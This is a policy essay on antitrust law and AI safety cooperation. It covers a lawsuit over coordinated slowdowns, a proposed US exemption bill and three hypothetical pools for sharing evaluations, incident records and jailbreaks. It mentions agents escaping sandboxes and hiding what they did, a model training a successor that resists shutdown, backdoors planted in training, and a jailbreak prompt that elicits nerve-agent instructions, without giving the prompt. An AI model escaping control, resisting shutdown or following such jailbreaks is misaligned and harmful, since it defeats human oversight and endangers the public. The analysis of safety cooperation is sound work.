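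Hanley and Rao, who called the request for an exemption "a ruse", come from the anti-monopoly side of the debate. They would agree with Trump on little else, but they share his suspicion that large developers want rules that protect their position. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, believes that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He is therefore asking a court to stop the companies from slowing down together.

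Amodei wrote that Anthropic had faced similar accusations whenever it argued for regulation, with critics alleging hype and "regulatory capture" (shaping rules to suit oneself). His best reply is Anthropic's decision to let in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The decision exposes the company to criticism and places no burden on anybody else, so it is hard to explain as a plan to weaken competition. It is less useful as evidence about the slowdown, because a company can let in outside evaluators and still work at full speed.

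Amodei helped the critics when he wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but it describes what an antitrust plaintiff has to show. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, and an agreement protects it from that loss.

Amodei's next proposal relied more on the government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. In September he had wanted companies to coordinate limits with government support. He now summarised that step as governments and industry working together, and stressed that Anthropic's own first measures were voluntary and unilateral. He did not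 mention the lawsuit as a reason, but the change makes good legal sense, because if Congress sets a speed limit, each company can obey it without an agreement with its competitors. The companies may also lobby for that law together.

### A shared repair and a shared delay

Suppose a developer delays its new model for three months to repair a serious flaw, and 200,000 customers leave for a competitor. If the two companies had agreed to wait for each other, those customers would have had no better model to switch to, and both companies could have taken their time. The agreement might well make the models safer, but it would do so by removing the customers' choice, so it would be legally suspect however good the repair was.

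If the first company instead describes the flaw to its competitor, the two still race to release their models, as in the earlier jailbreak example. The description may even speed up the second company's release, because its engineers no longer have to find the flaw themselves.

The two kinds of agreement also require different information. Companies can exchange jailbreaks without knowing each other's launch dates, but companies that agree on a pace have to follow each other's training runs, computing power and release plans to check that everyone is keeping to it. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if its closest competitors did so "in a verifiable manner". Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. An evaluator who checks one company's safety practices and publishes the results is fairly uncontroversial. If the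 same evaluator told competitors how far the company's next model had progressed, the arrangement would resemble the monitoring that cartels use to catch members who cheat.

Developers also compete on safety itself. Amodei asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A plaintiff could use this as evidence that a common limit on safety practices would restrain real competition. The same evidence doesn't count against sharing findings, and Amodei also wants competitors to adopt safety techniques that a company publishes.

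The antitrust agencies could recognise this difference without waiting for Congress. Lawfare suggests they announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would reassure engineers who exchange jailbreaks, but it would do little for executives who want to agree on a pace of development, because limiting development is not research, even when research is the reason for the limit. Congress is also considering an exemption for some security work, which the next section applies to particular pools.

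### When one forum does both

Three of the four defendants in *Buist* belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where they already exchange jailbreaks, and the same three are planning the Standards Authority. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand documents about the defendants' contacts with each other. A judge can limit the search and keep sensitive documents confidential. But if the same people discuss jailbreaks in one meeting and the speed of development in the next, the defendants' lawyers will find it hard to argue that the notes from the first meeting are irrelevant.

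An injunction could also stop useful exchanges. The carmakers' 1969 smog decree barred the exchange of confidential technical information as well as collusion. A similar order against AI developers could forbid them to discuss unreleased models, which would rule out some of the most useful warnings. Even without an order, company lawyers may stop researchers from calling their counterparts. They were already reluctant to allow these calls, and a pending lawsuit over weeks of joint work gives them a good reason to refuse.

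The hardest cases will be warnings that lead several companies to stop work. In late September OpenAI said that its agents had again escaped from a sandbox and that it was pausing training for a second time, according to a Fortune headline. Suppose a pool had passed a warning about the escape to two competitors, and both paused similar training within days. Each would have responded sensibly to the same danger. But if the companies were also using the pool to negotiate the pace of development, a plaintiff would cite three pauses in a week as proof of a deal.

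The companies can reduce this risk by keeping the two activities in separate organisations with different staff. The people who exchange findings should not attend talks on pace. Before pausing in response to a warning, a member should record its own reasons, as it should before blocking a suspicious customer. It should not ask whether the others will pause too. If the Standards Authority has any role in decisions about pace, it should not also run the exchange of jailbreaks, even though one organisation would be cheaper and the same specialists could serve both.

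## The proposed US antitrust exemption, tested on three AI pools

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let AI developers share security findings or agree to hold back a model without breaking antitrust law. Its sponsors are Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) and Representatives George Whitesides (Democrat) and Bob Latta (Republican).

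The bill's sponsors present it mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that copy American models. Sen. Adam Schiff's office's summary of the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The bill would cover much more than copying, but still only part of what AI developers could usefully pool.

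### The six risks

The exemption applies only to work on six "covered" security risks. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What the AI system might do | Example |
|---|---|
| Be stolen, distilled or weaponised by a hostile country in a way that seriously threatens national security | A state laboratory copies a model through thousands of false accounts |
| Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | A model guides a beginner through growing a pathogen |
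| Disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | An agent disables the controls of a power grid |
| Substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, restrict or switch off the system | Agents escape from a sandbox and hide what they did |
| Improve AI systems on its own, creating a substantial risk of any of the above | A model trains a successor that resists being shut down |
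| Be open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits a hostile country | An outsider plants a backdoor in a model during training |

The hostile countries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The bill covers a system's potential to cause these harms, including during training and testing, so developers could share information about near misses contained in the laboratory. California's incident law excluded the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's definition of unauthorised access also includes manipulating training data, which the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity does not adequately cover.

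Most everyday failures, even harmful ones, fall outside the six risks. The list probably doesn't cover a model that discriminates against job applicants, gives bad medical advice or explains how to make an illegal drug.

Even on distillation, the bill is narrower than its publicity suggests. The first risk concerns a hostile country or an "entity owned, controlled, or directed by" one. A privately owned Chinese developer may be neither, although a court might read the phrase broadly in light of Congress's concerns. If the suspected copier were French or American, developers would have to show that the copying created one of the other risks.

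### One exemption for sharing, another for delay

The bill contains two exemptions. The information exemption protects two or more organisations that exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its biologists or computers to run a test. The organisations do not have to sign a written contract or notify the government.

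The delay exemption protects agreements to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. Before acting, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They don't have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no maximum length for the delay. The department must keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn that companies had agreed to delay a new model.

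In 2025, Felstead had suggested a similar exception for safety pauses, but only through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". The delay exemption is neither transparent nor time-limited, but it is at least partly reviewable because the Justice Department can ask a court to stop an agreement.

One clause states that the bill does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, but it refers only to the information exemption. The summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing and boycotts as conduct that "stays illegal", without mentioning this limit.

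The sponsors may have had a good reason for leaving agreed delays out of the clause. If several developers release a model only to trusted partners, everyone else could call that a boycott, so a ban on boycotts might cancel the delay exemption. That reason does not apply to price-fixing. Developers might argue that they agreed on a very high price to limit the use of a dangerous model. That argument would probably fail the bill's test of purpose, but the sponsors could have ruled it out by applying the ban on price-fixing to both exemptions.

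The clause also omits two exclusions found in its equivalent in the 2015 cybersecurity law, which does not permit exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. The omission may help developers warn each other about a suspicious account or a flaw in an unreleased model, but it also removes the clearest barrier to telling a competitor when a model will launch.

### What a company would have to prove

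A company that relied on either exemption would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for an "exclusive purpose". The bill still allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes, but does not define how much counts as insubstantial.

The burden of proof matters because some security work is also good for business. American developers would gain customers if they stopped Chinese companies from copying their models. A plaintiff could use emails about lost sales to argue that security was not the exclusive purpose, and the developers would have to persuade the court otherwise, often after handing over documents. The exemption might therefore help them win a lawsuit without sparing them most of its cost.

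A company that receives information must use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. If its red team passed a competitor's report to the sales department, the company could lose its antitrust protection. The competitor could probably keep its own, because this condition applies to the recipient.

The Justice Department could seek an injunction against companies that fail to prove their purpose. It could also stop companies that acted in good faith if it showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a long American pause might increase those risks by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

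Three developers might delay their models for six months because of a sincere but mistaken fear. If the delay had no effect on anyone's safety, the department could not stop it, and subscribers could not recover anything for the six months of improvements they lost. The bill's exemption depends on what the companies meant to achieve, and a court would consider the results only if the delay made people less safe.

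An earlier version gave the government more control. Under the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered in June, developers planning a delay would have notified the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could have removed the exemption by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill drops the FTC's role and requires the Justice Department to go to court.

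### Where the bill stands

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9914 in the House and S. 5105 in the Senate. In late August the House version was still with the Judiciary Committee and had not had a vote, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

Its supporters have also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year. Schiff and Banks also submitted an amendment to the Senate's 2027 defence bill. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, meaning senators could take it up later but had not adopted it. Neither route appears to have produced a law by early December.

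The White House is a further obstacle because the July bill combines coordination it supports with coordination it has mocked. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October it was describing the developers' request for permission to slow down together as "moat-digging", or keeping competitors out.

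### A jointly owned evaluation suite

In one hypothetical pool, four frontier developers set up a company to write and run tests for biological and chemical weapons capability. The tests are good, and government departments and banks start asking AI suppliers for a passing score. A startup then applies to have its model tested, and the four owners turn it down.

Writing the test suite together carries little antitrust risk under current US law. It is joint research, so a court would judge it under the rule of reason, and the owners could limit damages by notifying the antitrust agencies. Refusing access to non-members is riskier than any other feature of the pool. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the news agency's members pooled their reporting, and its rules helped them exclude their local competitors. The Supreme Court held that those rules violated the Sherman Act, even though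 the competitors could get news elsewhere. The startup in the example would have a stronger complaint, because no other test would satisfy its customers.

EU law leads to a similar result. The four owners may well exceed the 25 per cent market share that the block exemption for joint research allows. But under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation, an agreement on a technical standard normally raises no problem if anyone may take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The owners could publish how they choose and mark the questions without publishing the questions.

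The bill would cover the development of this suite, since weapons capability is one of the six risks and the permitted purposes include evaluating and testing. But development hardly needed an exemption, and the bill would not protect the refusal, because the information exemption does not permit boycotts.

A suite that measures factual errors, such as the short factual questions OpenAI put to Claude in the 2025 cross-test, would get no exemption. Naming the wrong singer does not help anyone build a weapon or damage a power grid, and it does not help a model escape human control. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, quotes John Connell, a Google executive, as saying the bill would help the industry collaborate on "much-needed standard and benchmarks". That is true only of benchmarks for the six risks. Developers could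 still build an accuracy suite together under the rule of reason, and they would probably be safe.

Mixing the two kinds of test in one suite would create a needless dispute. If 900 questions were about pathogens and 100 about history, a plaintiff could argue that the history questions, a tenth of the suite, are more than an "insubstantial part". The developers should therefore keep the two kinds in separate projects with separate contracts.

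The access problem has a simpler solution. The company should test any developer's model at a published price, on the same terms as its owners' models. It can turn away an applicant that leaks questions or refuses security checks, provided the rules are public and someone other than the owners decides. Nobody, including the owners, needs to see the hidden questions. The International Center for Law & Economics has asked the agencies to promise favourable treatment for safety standards that stay "open and nondiscriminatory", and a suite run this way would qualify.

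### An incident database

In a second pool, several developers send incident records to a custodian, which passes them on to the other members. One record reads, "On 10 February an agent escaped from its sandbox during final checks on a model that will launch on 3 March." Engineers at the other companies need to know about the escape, but they don't need the launch date, which would be useful to their sales departments.

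The riskiest feature of this pool is that it reveals release plans, since competitors could then relax their own schedules. Removing the date would not be enough, because the words "final checks" also show that a launch is near.

American courts would judge the exchange under the rule of reason. The joint-research law would protect most of the record but not marketing or distribution plans that the project doesn't reasonably need. EU law might implicate every competitor that read the entry without objecting, even if the entry came through a custodian.

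The bill would probably cover the escape, since it shows that a system can weaken its developer's control. The launch date is harder to assess, because the developer would struggle to explain what security purpose it served. Yet one careless line in a ten-page report could count as an insubstantial part of the exchange, and then the bill might protect the whole report. That would be bad for customers, because the launch date could be the most commercially valuable information in it.

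Members can avoid the problem by having the custodian remove launch dates, model names and testing stages before anyone else sees the records. As a second safeguard, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy institute ITIF, proposes safe harbours for data that are aggregated, anonymised or sufficiently old. ITIF wants the agencies to start by restoring a rule they wrote for healthcare in 1996 and have since withdrawn. Under that rule, an independent party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of the figure.

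That rule would suit yearly statistics on sandbox escapes, but warnings would arrive too late to be useful. OpenAI's staff first saw agents exchanging messages in late May 2026. With a three-month wait, competitors would have heard about it in late August, more than a month after the break-in at Hugging Face. The custodian should send urgent technical warnings without waiting, with the commercial details removed, and apply the rule only to figures that compare companies.

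The bill would do less for this pool than for the other two. It doesn't protect developers from customers who sue over an accident, regulators who investigate one, or a state such as California that accuses a developer of carelessness. It keeps notices of agreed delays out of public records, but not incident records. A developer's lawyers could therefore refuse to share an incident record even if they had no antitrust concerns.

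### An exchange of red-team findings

The third case is a jailbreak. One developer's red team finds a prompt that makes its own model and three competitors' models explain how to produce a nerve agent. The developer sends the prompt to the three competitors. On a call, someone suggests that all four companies install the same filter on 1 June.

The fastest company might have been able to install a filter on 10 May, so waiting for the others could leave its model vulnerable for another 22 days. A common filter would also give all four models the same weakness if somebody found a way around it. The argument for acting together is that attackers who found one model repaired would try the next.

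Agreeing on a common fix or date is therefore the riskiest feature, for safety as well as competition. Sharing the jailbreak would probably survive the rule of reason. But an American court might treat the common date as an agreement to hold back a safety improvement, as the government alleged in the smog case. In Europe, carmakers were fined for their agreement on AdBlue tanks even though they never carried it out.

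The bill would clearly protect sharing the prompt. If the companies agreed to withdraw their models until they had repaired them, the delay exemption could apply, provided they notified the Justice Department first. An agreement to hold back a finished filter would be much harder to defend. The companies might say that a visible repair to one model would alert attackers to the flaw in the others, and occasionally that would be true. In other cases, the department could argue that the agreement increased the danger.

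Computer security offers a better way to use a common date. In 2017 chipmakers and software companies learned of Spectre and Meltdown, serious flaws in most modern processors, and planned to publish the details together in January 2018. The shared date didn't prevent Apple from protecting its customers against Meltdown earlier, in updates it released in December.

AI developers can do the same by agreeing only on how long to keep an attack secret. Each company would then choose its own repair, install it as soon as it was ready, and decide alone whether to withdraw its model in the meantime.

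The bill would help this pool the most. Its information exemption would cover an engineer's call to a counterpart about a new attack, even without the contract that the joint-research law requires. But the exemption would apply only to jailbreaks that relate to the six risks. Sharing a prompt that produces racist abuse or a recipe for an illegal drug would not be protected, so engineers would have to recognise the difference before calling.

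Even with a US exemption, all three pools would be subject to European law if they affected competition in Europe. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), an early analysis of cooperation between AI developers under EU law, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued that careful design could ease the tension between such cooperation and competition rules. A global developer has to do that design work anyway, so a US exemption is somewhat less valuable to it. Open testing, redacted records and independent repairs would reduce the legal risk in both the US and Europe.

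### Exemption, guidance or existing law?

The disagreement is partly about who might sue. Just Security, whose writers helped develop the proposal behind the bill, argues that federal agency guidance would be welcome but not enough, because it could not stop private lawsuits or state-law claims. Congress took 20 months to follow the agencies' 2014 cybersecurity statement with a law, and the writers expect the next 20 months of AI development to bring dangers that companies can't handle alone.

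Their legal point is correct, as the table shows. It compares the main remedies, including one that already exists.

| Remedy | Effect on federal agencies | Effect on private and state suits | Covers a factual-error suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidance | Shows what they are likely to leave alone, until they withdraw it | Not binding, though a judge may find it persuasive | It could |
| Business review letter | Gives the Justice Department's present view of one plan | Not binding | Yes, if the members ask |
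| Existing joint-research law, with notice | They must argue under the rule of reason | The same, and a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss | Yes |
| The July bill | Defeats a case if the members prove good faith and purpose | The same, including claims under most state antitrust laws | No |

The risk of private suits seems to be a strong argument for an exemption mainly where developers want to delay something. The subscribers who sued in *Buist v. Anthropic* objected to an alleged slowdown, and it is hard to see what a subscriber loses when two companies fix the same jailbreak. A rejected startup has a much better reason to sue over an evaluation suite, but the bill would not protect the suite's owners from that claim.

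Antitrust specialists are also most hostile to an exemption when it would cover agreements to delay releases. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. "Virtually no one" wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that existing law can deal with genuine safety work but that guidance would help. One specialist wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for review letters. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns within the present rules.

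Their objections are good. One specialist pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", as the steelmakers and the boiler-control company did. Another worried that new technology would make a statute obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. AI developers may see that flexibility as a defect, because the agencies withdrew the last guidelines without replacing them.

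A specialist who rejects special protection for joint delays might still accept it for exchanging jailbreaks, but the Chamber did not present that case separately.

Some critics think developers need no new protection. Miller finds more room for collective safety work in existing law than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao also favour safety talks without an exemption, until Washington shows what they call "real leadership". Even Felstead, who wants reform, doubts that most safety collaboration breaks the law. He points out that agencies have limited resources and do not open an investigation just because competitors work together. But he thinks a developer's lawyers may find this "cold comfort", since they have to give advice before they know whether there will be a lawsuit.

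Guidance seems the easiest remedy to obtain. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024 (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). He is much less receptive to an exemption. In September he said that companies seeking one along with new regulation were asking for "barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but it suggests that the FTC would rather issue guidance than support an exemption.

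The comments the agencies received this spring would also give them a good place to start. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wrote to ask for guidance on AI safety and security. The venture capital firm a16z (2026), whose startups would suffer if the largest developers colluded, wants safe harbours for AI evaluation and for sharing information about misuse. It would still treat exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans as "highly suspect". That distinction is close to the one between sharing a jailbreak and sharing a launch date.

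For the evaluation suite and the incident database, guidance and a business review letter would probably be enough. Both are standing projects with written rules, so their members can wait several months for an answer. The Justice Department could also invite applications, as Felstead suggests, which would show developers that applying is not an admission of guilt.

The case for a statute is stronger for exchanging red-team findings, because engineers cannot wait for a letter each time they find an attack. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". That is a good reason to try a statute, even for people who suspect that companies mostly use antitrust law as an excuse.

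But none of the three pools needs the delay exemption. Its supporters want it for other purposes, such as giving the government longer to examine new models, or releasing a powerful model only to trusted partners so that Chinese companies cannot copy it. Just Security argues that one developer cannot prevent this copying alone, because Chinese companies might be able to copy a comparable model from another developer instead. The argument is reasonable, but a limited release also keeps the model from ordinary customers and from startups that might compete with its developer. Congress could pass the information exemption by itself, restore the 2015 law's restriction on exchanging future competitive plans, and debate agreed delays separately.
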